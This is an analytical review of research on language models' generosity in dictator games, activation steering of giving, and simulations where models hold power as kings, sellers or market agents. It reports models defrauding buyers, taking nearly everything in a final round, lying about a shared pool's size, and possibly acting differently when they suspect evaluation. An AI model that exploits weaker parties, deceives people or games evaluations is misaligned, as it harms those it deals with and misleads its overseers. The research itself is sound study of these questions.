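Swapping the System 2 features cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the generous and selfish prompts. Swapping the System 1 features cut it by 1.0 point. Swapping a random set of the same size, drawn from the selected features in neither group, cut it by only 0.6 points, even though those features also differed between the two prompts. The reverse swap, from generous to selfish, raised giving in a similar pattern.

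The fairness and self-interested features also had a large effect as a group, while features that promoted emotional words such as "sad" or "happy" had little. The influential features may therefore have more to do with how to divide money than with feelings about the recipient. But the sorting by words was crude, because one match among ten tokens was enough to classify a feature, and the list for self-interest included "all", "poor" and "cannot".

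### One direction, several games

Swapping requires a matching prompt to take values from. For a more general method, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 System 1 and System 2 features into a steering vector. They multiplied each feature's pattern by the change in its strength from the selfish prompt to the generous one, then added the results together within each layer. They could then steer the model under a neutral prompt by replacing its activity *h* with

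*h* + *α* × (steering vector).

Setting *α* to 1 adds the full difference between the selfish and generous characters, and setting it to −1 subtracts that difference. Dictator gifts moved toward an equal split as *α* increased and toward zero as it decreased.

The researchers then used the same vector in other games. In the trust game, an investor with $100 decides how much to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and may send some of it back. As the investor, Llama sent 16.4% on average without steering, 43.2% with *α* at 1, and 2.8% with *α* at −1. The vector also changed offers in the ultimatum game, contributions in a public goods game, and gifts in dictator games where the recipient got a quarter or four times what the model gave up.

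One internal change moved Llama's choices in all these games, so at least some of the same mechanisms probably influence them all. Behavioral studies cannot provide this kind of evidence. However, the prompts all asked for a single whole number in similar phrases. The results show that the vector's effect carries over to different payoffs, but they are weaker evidence that it carries over to different wordings.

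Zhang and colleagues also tried the vector on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, to check whether steering just made the model write larger numbers. One puzzle asks for the price of a ball, given that a bat and ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more. The answers barely changed. This counts against the larger-numbers explanation, but each puzzle has one right answer, and steering may have little effect when a model is confident in its answer.

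### Kindness or equal shares?

In the ultimatum game, Llama also played the responder and stated the lowest offer it would accept. Steering toward generosity raised that minimum. A rule that everyone should get about half explains this better than kindness does, because it makes a player give more as a dictator and insist on more as a responder. A kinder responder should usually accept less, since refusing an offer hurts the proposer.

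The results would also fit a push toward larger numbers that only affects questions about dividing money. A larger number meant a more generous choice in every game except the one that asked for the responder's minimum, and that minimum also rose.

In the trust game, the investor may get something back, so the model might have sent more because it expected a larger return. In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse, so the model might have offered more to avoid a refusal. A vector for non-reciprocal generosity should raise dictator gifts without making the model ask for more when it is the recipient, a standard that Zhang and colleagues' vector doesn't meet.

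Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, defined altruism in almost the opposite way. They studied a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the responder in the ultimatum game, and counted accepting an offer as altruistic and refusing it as unaltruistic. By that standard, Zhang and colleagues' "generous" vector makes a responder less altruistic. But a purely selfish responder would also accept any positive offer, so this measure cannot separate altruism from self-interest.

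Their results do suggest that steering can work in larger models. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's activity whether it will accept an offer, and used it to find a direction for steering. By varying the steering strength, they could set the lowest offer the model accepted at different levels between about 30 and 60 out of 100. Prompting alone had a similar effect, with the minimum shifting between roughly 10 and 40 when they varied how many worked examples in the prompt ended in acceptance. A good prompt can sometimes control the choice just as well as steering, so the main advantage of looking inside a model is what it may reveal about causes.

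### Directions from other comparisons

Cook and colleagues steered four models with control vectors, which don't need a sparse autoencoder. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, describing the model as, for example, a "rationally optimizing agent" in one and a "fair and equitable agent" in the other. The vector was the difference in the model's activity between the two prompts.

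All the pairs were about a currency trader who could sell at a discount, a disguised version of the dictator game. The vector changed answers to that story only slightly, perhaps because the story already led models to keep nearly everything. It changed answers considerably in the original dictator game, where the model divided a pot with the user. Steering toward self-interest moved gifts toward zero, and steering toward fairness moved them toward half. Even Gemma 3, which otherwise gave nothing, moved toward equal splits at extreme steering strengths.

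The vector carried over from one story to a very different one, which fills a gap in Zhang and colleagues' evidence. However, the contrast was between fairness and rational optimization, so the vector may partly represent how strongly the model treats the task as a money-maximizing problem.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) derived a vector for altruism from prompts even less like the dictator game. They had Qwen 2.5 7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers, with instructions to be altruistic or not. The vector was the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two conditions. Adding it raised the model's average dictator gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Steering also changed the model's explanations, which used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response under strong steering away from altruism but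 almost never under equally strong steering toward it.

A gift of $55 is slightly more than an equal split, so a rule of equal division doesn't fully explain it. But Sun and Zhang also found that steering can affect a model's wording and its choices differently. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could compensate them, strong steering tripled the altruism rating that another model gave its responses but raised the amount it paid by only half. A vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving in several games but made its choices less forgiving.

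Steering away from altruism also worked poorly. Weak steering lowered gifts slightly, but stronger steering raised them again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model. Zhang and colleagues could both raise and lower giving, perhaps because their vector came from a comparison in which most of the change was toward selfishness.

An earlier attempt on Llama 3.1 8B had much less success. In *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2025) gave the model male and female personas in a dictator game and computed the average difference in activity between them as a vector. Ma removed the parts of this vector that overlapped with other details of the game, such as the persona's age, and kept only the part aligned with the difference between giving $10 and giving nothing. Ma then added the resulting vector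 at 31 layers and 61 strengths, running 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations.

The steering was meant to control how much the persona's gender affected giving. In 320 combinations (17%), female and male personas differed significantly in how often they gave. Female personas gave more often in 315 of these, even though many of the combinations were supposed to weaken or reverse the effect of gender. The strength and sign of the steering had almost no relationship with the result.

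Steering may not have affected the gender gap. In the games without steering, female personas gave slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the true difference is that size, repeating the experiment without steering would produce a significant result about one time in five.

This may be because Ma added the same vector to male and female personas, which could make both give more or less without necessarily changing the gap between them. The vector was also tiny, because little of the gender difference lined up with the decision to give. Ma's results therefore don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who steered the amount given rather than the effect of a persona. Ma's results show that finding a concept inside a model doesn't guarantee a way to control how it affects the model's choices.

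### A character or a disposition?

Zhang and colleagues found their features by asking the model to be generous or selfish. A model must represent selfishness to portray a selfish person, so the features may represent the character that the model is playing. Steering under a neutral prompt doesn't rule this out, because adding the activity that the word "selfish" produces may have much the same effect as adding the word itself.

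Zhang and colleagues showed that changing these features is enough to change the model's choices, but they did not show that the features normally produce those choices. They acknowledge that the features may be only part of the process. If the same features determine what the model gives when nobody assigns it a character, they should be active under neutral prompts, and switching them off should change the usual gift of 46.4%. Their strength should also help predict how much the gift varies between neutral wordings.

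In an abstract from April 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented their work as a framework for aligning models with human values. In the October revision, they describe it more narrowly as a way to study the computational basis of decisions. The narrower description is more accurate because they tested only one model, which has 8 billion parameters, is more than two years old and answered without reasoning. Newer models that write thousands of words before choosing may decide how much to give quite differently.

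Even if the features represent a real disposition, being able to adjust it has the drawback that people could also make a model less generous. Zhang and colleagues' vector worked in both directions, and anyone who can modify a model's activity while it runs could use the same method without changing the model's instructions.

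## Longer simulations in which one side holds the power

In a dictator game, the choice of how much to share is obvious. It can be less obvious in longer simulations, where a model has a task, such as selling products or managing a common resource, and can take advantage of someone while pursuing another goal. Some models that share generously in dictator games exploit the weaker side in these simulations, even when nobody has told them to maximize profit. But one sentence in the prompt can almost stop the exploitation. The weaker side also usually has some way to respond, unlike the recipient in a dictator game.

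### What the extra steps add

A seller in a simulated market makes many decisions about prices and quality, and the prompt doesn't single out the ones where it could cheat a buyer. The model also can't fall back on an equal split as easily, because questions such as how much of a shared pool to leave in the seventh month have no familiar answer.

The extra steps also make the results harder to interpret. A model may show restraint for strategic reasons, or ruin the other players because it plans badly. If it exploits them after being told to make as much money as possible, it may only be following instructions.

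Unequal outcomes can also arise when neither side has power over the other. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had six models haggle over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both. But either side could refuse a deal, so these gaps are better evidence about bargaining than about generosity.

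### Bosses, kings and a shared pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four agents, normally all running on the same model, share a pool of $120 for up to 12 months. Each month they take money out, and whatever they leave doubles, to a maximum of $120. The group can therefore take $60 a month, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses and the game ends.

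The simulation has four versions:

- With equal power, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
- With a boss, three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took, then takes up to $30.
- With a king, three peasants choose first, and the king can then take everything that remains.
- In the last version, the king also tells the peasants how large the pool is before they choose, and can lie.

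An agent that takes *z* dollars in a month when the group leaves *R* dollars in the pool has a payoff of

*z*/3 + *R*/4.

If the king takes another $3, it gains $1 from the first term and loses $0.75 from the second, a net gain of $0.25. Each peasant loses $0.75, so the peasants together lose nine times what the king gains.

A selfish king should still take everything if the game lasts one month, but not if it lasts 12. If the peasants take $12 each, $84 is left. A king that takes all of it earns $28 once and nothing afterward. A king that takes $24 earns $23 and leaves $60, which doubles to bring the total back to $120 for the next month.

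Borah ran each version five times with each of 11 models. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 months. The last column covers only the version in which the king could not lie. It shows the average share the king took each month of the money the peasants left.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie | King's average take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15% |
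| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Overall, the pool lasted in 52 of 55 runs with equal power, 36 with a boss, 15 with a king, and 7 with a king who could lie. The differences between versions are large, but the five runs of each model are not independent tests, because Borah set the temperature to zero and several models produced identical results every time.

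The king's average share can be misleading when the pool collapses early. Llama's king took $60 of the $75 available in the first month, or 80%, and nothing in the second, when the peasants took most of what was left. Those two months average 40%, close to o3's average, but o3's pool usually lasted much longer.

The number of collapses also doesn't reflect exploitation that leaves the pool intact. GPT-5's boss took about $30 every month, twice the sustainable share, and the pool survived because the workers took only about $9 each. By the payoff formula, the boss earned about $26 a month and each worker about $19, whereas each of the four would have earned $20 if everyone had taken $15.

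### Restraint until the last month

Most of the restraint GPT-4o showed as king before the last month was probably strategic. The pool survived in all five runs, and human raters classified 90% of a sample of the king's explanations as prosocial. In one run the king took nothing in the first month, explaining that this would encourage the peasants to act sustainably. But in the last month its take rose from about $15 to about $75, and it explained that it no longer needed to consider the pool's future.

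The last month is also the closest to a dictator game, because the peasants have already moved and won't move again. Suppose they took $12 each. If the king also takes $12, everyone's payoff is $22. If it takes $75, its payoff rises to about $27 and each peasant's falls to about $6. In dictator games, GPT-4o usually gave about half. Here it could have made the payoffs equal at little cost to itself, but it didn't.

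Models can take more at the end even when they have no power over others. In the equal-power runs with Llama, Grok and Gemini, the total payoffs are exactly what they would be if everyone took $15 a month for 11 months and $30 in the last, which empties the pool. These models seem to have dropped their restraint once there were no later months to save the pool for.

Borah compares the kings with 19 human kings from the original experiment, who took $18.16 on average. The human kings played only once and had no future months to protect, so GPT-4o's last month is a fairer comparison than its first. Its king took about four times as much as the human kings in the last month, after taking $17.40 in the first, close to the human average.

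### Why the pool collapsed

GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Mistral Large took everything or nearly everything in the first month, which is a poor strategy even for a king who cares only about his own payoff. In one run, GPT-4o mini's king correctly calculated its payoff for the current month and took $72 of the $78 available, but did not account for the other 11 months. Yet when asked directly in a separate test, GPT-4o mini almost always answered correctly that sustainable use would earn more over several months.

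The prompts may have contributed to this, because they explain how the pool regrows but the published versions never mention that it collapses below $12. As king, GPT-4o mini left $6 and called this a reasonable amount for the pool to regrow from. A warning might have saved some pools, but a king that takes 92% of the available money is not being generous.

Some collapses began with the peasants. Those played by o3 and GPT-5 often took a lot, up to the maximum of $30, because they expected the king to take whatever they left. The peasants therefore had some recourse against the king, since they moved first each month and could take up to $90 between them. This gave a king that planned ahead a selfish reason to keep them cooperative, except in the last month, when they had no way to respond.

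In the six models that Borah checked, kings that could lie misreported the size of the pool in 108 of 115 months. But the prompt had told them that the figure didn't need to be true, and had warned the peasants about this. A false figure didn't always lead to exploitation. In one run, o3's king announced $80 instead of $120 and then took nothing. Across these six models, letting kings lie did not significantly shorten the time the pool lasted, but it raised the king's average take from 56% to 65%.

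The prompts included the payoff formula but no instruction to maximize payoffs. Even so, the GPT-4o agent playing the king wrote in the last month that maximizing its payoff was its goal. It probably wasn't imitating greedy kings from fiction, since GPT-4o behaved almost identically when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels. GPT-4o may tend to treat a payoff formula as a score to maximize, at least when it identifies no reason to protect future payoffs.

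### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

A garage may know that a car needs only a cheap repair and still charge for an expensive one. Economists call such services credence goods, because customers often can't tell what they needed even after they have paid. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 as every buyer and seller.

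Each market has four sellers and four buyers. Half of the buyers' problems are small and half are big. A cheap treatment costs the seller $2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and fixes both. A fixed problem is worth $10 to the buyer. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and buyers either choose a seller or stay out of the market and receive $1.60. A buyer who chooses a seller must accept and pay for the treatment.

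Sellers can undertreat a buyer by using the cheap treatment on a big problem, or overcharge by providing the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. In the one-shot market with no rules, sellers without an assigned goal set average prices of about $5 for the cheap treatment and $8 for the expensive one. At those prices, a seller who treats a big problem honestly earns $2, and so does the buyer. If the seller instead uses the cheap treatment and charges $8, the seller earns $6, which is $4 more, and the buyer loses $8, which leaves the buyer $10 worse off than honest treatment would.

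Erlei and Meub compared three markets. The first had no rules. In the second, buyers could see which treatment they received, which prevents overcharging. In the third, sellers were liable and had to fix the problem. They also varied the seller's prompt, which either gave the seller no goal or told it to maximize its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, or to maximize their combined payoff.

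The table shows results from 16-round markets. The first figure in each cell is for anonymous sellers, and the second is for sellers that buyers could recognize from earlier rounds. The undertreatment rates cover buyers with big problems. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| Seller's goal | Undertreatment, no rules | Overcharging, no rules | Undertreatment, visible treatment |
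|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 100% / 87% | 62% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Own payoff | 100% / 100% | 99% / 95% | 97% / 100% |
| Fairness | 2% / 5% | 4% / 21% | 0% / 2% |
| Combined payoff | 6% / 3% | 7% / 7% | 3% / 13% |
| Human sellers | 73% / 64% | 79% / 62% | 53% / 36% |

Results in the one-shot markets were similar. With no rules, sellers with a selfish goal or no goal always planned to undertreat and overcharge. Fraud remained widespread among these sellers when treatment was visible, but it almost disappeared among sellers with a fairness or combined-payoff goal. Erlei and Meub tested liability only in one-shot markets, where it made undertreatment impossible. Under liability, sellers with a selfish goal or no goal still overcharged when they could, but this cost buyers little because their average price for each treatment was about $8.

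### What GPT-5.1 does without a goal

GPT-5.1 may have committed fraud simply because the prompt told it to maximize its own payoff. The sellers given no goal are more informative, because they undertreated buyers almost as often. But their prompt was not entirely neutral, since it told them to find a strategy and plan ahead and, in markets without liability, that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. A model could easily read this as a hint that cheating was part of the game.

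Adding one sentence about fairness to the prompt cut undertreatment from nearly 100% to 5% or less, so GPT-5.1 doesn't have a fixed tendency to defraud buyers. It seems to have assumed that it should make money when the prompt gave no goal, and otherwise to have adopted the goal it was given. Its fraud rates in the fairness and selfish conditions both reflect obedience to the prompt, so neither is good evidence of a generous or greedy disposition.

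Sellers with the fairness goal gave the expensive treatment to 25% to 39% of buyers with small problems, though it did nothing extra for them. Erlei and Meub suggest that these sellers were trying to make the two sides' payoffs more equal. If so, they did this even where it wasted money. When there were no rules, sellers told to maximize the combined payoff often charged so little that they lost about $0.80 to $1.10 each per round.

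People also often defrauded buyers, undertreating 73% of those with big problems in the anonymous market without rules. Different people took part in the dictator game experiments, but their gifts suggest that the same population can be generous in a dictator game and commit fraud in a market. A model that does both is therefore not necessarily unusual.

### Buyers who could have left

Buyers in this market had more recourse than the recipient in a dictator game. They could choose another seller or stay out, and after each round they could tell from their payoff whether the treatment had worked. In the one-shot market without rules, buyers refused to deal with sellers that had a selfish goal or no goal, so the fraud the sellers had planned never took place.

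Over 16 rounds, sellers lowered their prices and most buyers entered the market. Buyers then kept buying even though sellers kept undertreating them. In games with selfish, recognizable sellers and no rules, the four buyers together earned about $55 over the whole game. They could have protected themselves by staying out of the market, which would have earned them about $102.

Treatment still resembles a dictator game, because a buyer who has chosen a seller can't refuse the treatment or the bill. In the one-shot version, the seller also has no future business to protect. GPT-5.1's plans to cheat in that version are therefore stronger evidence about how it treats powerless people than its behavior in the longer markets, where it might also have learned that buyers would return.

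### Hidden quality and enforcement

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, used GPT-4o to simulate an online market in which only sellers know a product's quality before the sale. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, with five runs per condition. The platform fixed the prices:

| Product | Cost to seller | Price | Value to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
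| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |
| Low quality sold as high | $2 | $8 | $4 |

An honest high-quality sale earns each side $4. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earns the seller $6 and costs the buyer $4.

In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant to a product, staking money on their claim about its quality. The stake for a high-quality claim was $8. If the claim was false, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the stake, turning the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, a seller who cheats with a warrant earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly once *p* is above 25%.

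Counterfeit sales fell from about 46 per run with ratings alone to 14 with warrants, or from about 13% of sales to 3%. Total sales rose from 357 to 462, seller profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

Lei and colleagues conclude that the models exploit weaknesses in reputation systems without explicit instruction. The prompt set maximizing profit as the sellers' "sole objective" and stated that they could advertise any quality, though it didn't teach them any particular trick. The sellers' cheating is therefore weak evidence of a disposition to exploit people.

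It is more surprising that the sellers cheated so little. Buyers had enough money to buy everything, and they did, whatever the ratings. With a budget of $18, a seller could produce nine low-quality products and earn $54 a round by selling them as high-quality. Ten sellers doing this for ten rounds would have made $5,400. With ratings alone, they made $1,234, less than the $1,600 they could have earned by honestly selling four high-quality products each per round.

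GPT-4o may have been reluctant to cheat, but it also failed to find the most profitable honest strategy. The prompt also warned sellers that buyers might not be able to afford everything, so sellers had reason to worry about bad ratings. Without warrants, buyers had no effective recourse, because they could not get a refund and a bad rating didn't reduce the seller's sales, but the sellers may not have realized this.

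Warrants did not remove the incentive to cheat either, because they were optional. As Lei and colleagues note, a selfish seller could still have sold counterfeits without a warrant for a profit of $6 each. GPT-4o's sellers cheated less anyway, and their explanations shifted from repairing their reputations to improving quality and advertising honestly. Lei and colleagues think enforcement changed how the models reasoned. The sellers may also have misjudged the penalty, or the rules about false claims may have drawn their attention to honesty. Telling the sellers that products without warrants sell just as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

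Another test put sellers under financial pressure from higher fees, a price war or debt. With ratings alone, counterfeit sales were 7 to 10 per run, far below the earlier 46. Hardship probably didn't make the sellers more honest, because these runs also let them message each other. With warrants, counterfeits averaged zero under higher fees and 1 under debt, but 8 in the price war.

### The same models in dictator games

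Some models, or close relatives of them, appear in both kinds of study:

| Models | Dictator gift | Behavior with power in a longer simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% to 50% | As king, took about $75 in the last month |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | With no goal, undertreated 87% to 100% of buyers with big problems |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | As king, took everything in the first month |
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 | 49% | As king, took 26% of the available money in an average month |
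| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 Flash | 47% | As king, took 15% in an average month |

The gifts come from the experiments by Li and Shirado, Polachek and colleagues, and Cook and colleagues. The percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable, because a king also receives a quarter of whatever it leaves in the pool. The DeepSeek and Gemini rows compare different model generations, and Polachek and colleagues' GPT-5.1 may have been GPT-5.

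Gemma is the most consistent model, having given nothing as a dictator and left nothing as a king. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are the clearest cases of models that share in a dictator game but exploit a weaker party when a larger task gives them the opportunity. Their gifts as dictators would have been a poor guide to how they acted in those tasks.

Gemini 3.1 Flash's restraint was fragile even within one simulation. As king, it took the smallest average share of any model and kept the pool going in every run. Once it could misreport the pool's size, its average take rose to 52% and the pool lasted only three months. The peasants' payoffs and the king's right to take money had not changed, so a stable concern for the peasants would not explain the difference.

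GPT-4o gave money away in dictator games but took nearly everything in its last month as king. This difference could come from how the question is framed or from the 11 months before it. Researchers could test this by presenting the last month on its own, with the same payoffs and no history. If GPT-4o then chose an equal outcome, the months spent managing its payoff would be the likely cause of its original choice. If it still took nearly everything, the payoff formula or the right to take money would be a better explanation. A third version could describe the same choice as dividing money among four people, which would show whether GPT-4o shares only when the prompt presents the decision as sharing.

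## What role-played giving can show about more agentic systems

Most language models share imaginary money with a powerless partner, but this is only weak evidence that a more agentic system would share real resources with people. An agentic system is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. To get from a gift in a game to a prediction about such a system, an argument has to establish four things:

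1. The model gives in the game.
2. The gift comes from a disposition that holds across wordings, settings and stakes.
3. The disposition survives further training and greater capability.
4. The disposition still guides the system when its power over people is real.

A chain of claims like this can be much less likely to hold than any one claim in it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first claim is certain and each of the other three has a 60% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The probability that all four are true is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If the chain fails, a system might still share with people for another reason, such as later training aimed at sharing, but the game would not have predicted it.

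Experiments have largely settled that many models do give, with exceptions such as Gemma 3. The trouble starts with the reason for the gift.

### A giver with nothing to lose

A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that models don't stand to gain or lose any money in these games, and would have no use for it if they did. The commenter reasonably concludes that models may look more altruistic than they would under the conditions people face.

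Experiments on people seem to offer some reassurance. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 online participants to split £1, paying one group for certain, giving another a one-in-ten chance of payment, and paying the third nothing. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups, although the amounts varied less when the money was hypothetical.

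This probably does not carry over to models. A person imagining a pound can draw on knowing what it is like to want money, whereas a model may have nothing comparable. A pound is also so little that even the paid groups had almost nothing at stake.

The objection applies equally to selfish answers. Gemma 3 gains nothing by keeping the whole pot, so that choice is no stronger evidence of greed than an equal split is of kindness.

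Using tokens as the stakes doesn't clearly help, because a model may have no use for them. Researchers could instead make giving interfere with a goal the model was trained to pursue. For example, an agent might have 100 web searches for a research job, while an agent working for a stranger has none. If every search improves the first agent's chance of finishing, giving some away makes it less likely to achieve what its training rewards. The experiment would show how the agent weighs its own task against someone else's, though not whether it minds losing the searches.

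### The character that does the work

A model's tendencies can matter even if it wants nothing. Cook and colleagues write that language models "don't actually want anything", but they study the models' choices because training gives them tendencies that resemble preferences.

A deployed agent acts by producing text, just as a model does in a game. For example, it writes the command that transfers money or the message that refuses a customer's refund request. Developers train a model to play a particular character, usually a helpful and fair-minded assistant. If the model plays that character reliably, the same character may make the decisions both in the game and in deployment. It would then matter much less whether anything behind the character cares about money.

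A model's generosity in one role may not reliably predict its behavior in another, because the prompt can effectively determine which character it plays. GPT-5.1's simulated sellers cheated most buyers when the prompt included no goal, but very few when they were asked to be fair. A company that deploys an agent to cut costs may get a tough negotiator, and the assistant's giving in a dictator game would be a poor guide to how that negotiator will treat the company's suppliers.

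The reply does show that researchers can't dismiss the evidence just because it came from role-play. They need to know how many situations bring out the same character, and they can measure that.

### Models that know the experiment

Language models have been trained on text about the dictator game, and Cook and colleagues found signs in recent models' reasoning of familiarity with at least some of the research on games like it. They warn that such a model may act more like an economics student than a participant. They also describe a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari, in which the more advanced models often recognized which game they were playing and recalled the strategy that theory recommends.

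When Cook and colleagues asked Phi 4 why it had not chosen the self-interested option, it replied that its offer was closer to human behavior. If that accurately describes how it chose, the offer was based partly on a prediction of what people would do.

Less familiar versions of the game don't necessarily solve the problem. In some, the dictator can also take money from the recipient, which makes people less likely to give. GPT-4 had either learned this pattern in training or could infer it. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, it predicted that 77% of people would give something in the standard game and 56% in the version with taking. A model that gives less when it can take might therefore be reproducing a known result.

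Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated, which is different from recognizing a famous game. A model could recall the research and still treat the situation as real, or meet an unfamiliar story and suspect a test. In either case, it may give the answer it expects people to approve of. Cook and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone might judge its answers. Developers have since reported signs of test awareness in newer models.

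Gui and Toubia, whom Cook and colleagues also discuss, recommend dealing with this by telling the model how the experimental conditions differ, because this makes its behavior more stable. That may suit researchers who want to simulate people, but a prompt that reveals the experiment is about generosity also reveals which answer looks generous. Disguising the game, as in the currency exchange story, is more promising.

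### How much a disguise is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the two kinds of test. Imagine that a model is one of two types. The first is concerned about the recipient. The second has no such concern and only knows which answer people expect. After the model splits the money equally, the odds that it is the concerned type are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(equal split if concerned) / P(equal split if it only knows the expected answer).

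Suppose a concerned model splits equally with probability 0.90 in the ordinary game, and the other type with probability 0.85. In a disguised version, the probabilities are 0.70 for the concerned model and 0.20 for the other type. These numbers are all invented. The concerned model shares less often in the disguised version because even a kind person may see no reason to sell something at half price. The table shows how each result would change the opinion of someone who started out 50% confident that the model was concerned.

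| Result | If concerned | If it only knows the answer | Odds multiplied by | New probability that it is concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, equal split | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Ordinary game, another choice | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Disguised game, equal split | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Disguised game, another choice | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 27% |

An equal split in the ordinary game barely helps distinguish the two types, because both nearly always produce it. About 22 independent equal splits in that game would provide as much evidence as one in the disguised game. Running one prompt 22 times would not be enough, because the answers would all share that prompt's peculiarities.

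A disguised game provides weaker evidence when the model recognizes it as a test. If the model does so half the time and then answers as it would in the ordinary game, the concerned type splits equally with probability 0.80 and the other type with probability 0.525. An equal split then raises the odds that the model is the concerned type by a factor of only 1.5, which moves the observer's probability from 50% to 60%.

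The most important figure is the 0.20, and nobody knows its true value. A model with no concern for the recipient might still share in half of the disguised games because it generally tends to choose round, balanced numbers. The factor would then drop from 3.5 to 1.4. Researchers could roughly estimate the figure by disguising decisions in which an equal split helps nobody and counting how often models still choose it.

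### The same dispute about people

Economists have long disagreed about whether dictator games reveal a disposition in people. One of the main challenges came from List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 to divide. List then changed what the dictator could do:

| Version | Dictators who gave something | Average transfer to the other player |
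|---|---|---|
| Can give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Can also take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Can also take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Can also take up to $5, and both players worked for their money | 6% | −$1.00 |

The share of dictators who gave money fell by half when they also had the option to take $1. If dictators simply preferred some divisions of the money to others, that option should not have mattered much to people who would otherwise give, because someone who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing can still give $2.

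List suggests that the available options change what seems acceptable. In the standard game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice. When dictators can also take money, those who leave the other player's money alone can feel fairly decent. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that the option to take money could reverse people's generosity, and concluded that the gifts may be an artifact of the experiment.

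However, the dictators were not purely selfish. Many took less than they could, and when both players had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took. They may have had a stable respect for other people's property and only a weak wish to give them more.

Versions of the dictator game that allow taking are probably more relevant to AI agents, because an agent with access to accounts and files can usually take as well as give. Ma found that eight of 11 models gave less when taking was possible, so an equal split in the standard game probably overstates how well a model would treat someone whose property it controls.

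A more realistic game might produce steadier behavior. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) had 288 students play versions in which the recipient either chose to enter the game or entered at random. When recipients entered at random, adding the option to take from them lowered the share of givers from 64% to 42%. When recipients chose to enter, the share fell only from 50% to 43%.

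Abraham and Krčál see this as tentative evidence that the second version measures something more stable. But the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, and the average transfer fell more when recipients had chosen to enter, by about 50 units compared with 38. The study is weak evidence that letting recipients choose solves the problem.

### Giving when nobody has mentioned an experiment

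People in a laboratory know that they are being studied, much as a model may suspect that it is being evaluated. Winking and Mizer ran an experiment in Las Vegas on people who did not know they were being studied. According to the blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, an actor approached people waiting alone at bus stops, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered them $20 in casino chips while a second actor stood nearby, talking on the phone. In some cases the first actor added that the person could split the chips with the man on the phone.

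None of the 60 people in these two conditions gave the second actor any chips. If even 5% of such people were inclined to share, the chance that none of the 60 would do so is less than 5%. In the paper's abstract, which Decision Science News reproduces, Winking and Mizer warn that experiments may substantially inflate how often people appear generous.

The bus stop study differed somewhat from a dictator game, though. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, readers pointed out that many people dislike starting a conversation with a stranger. The stranger also had no particular claim to the chips, whereas a laboratory recipient has usually turned up for the same experiment.

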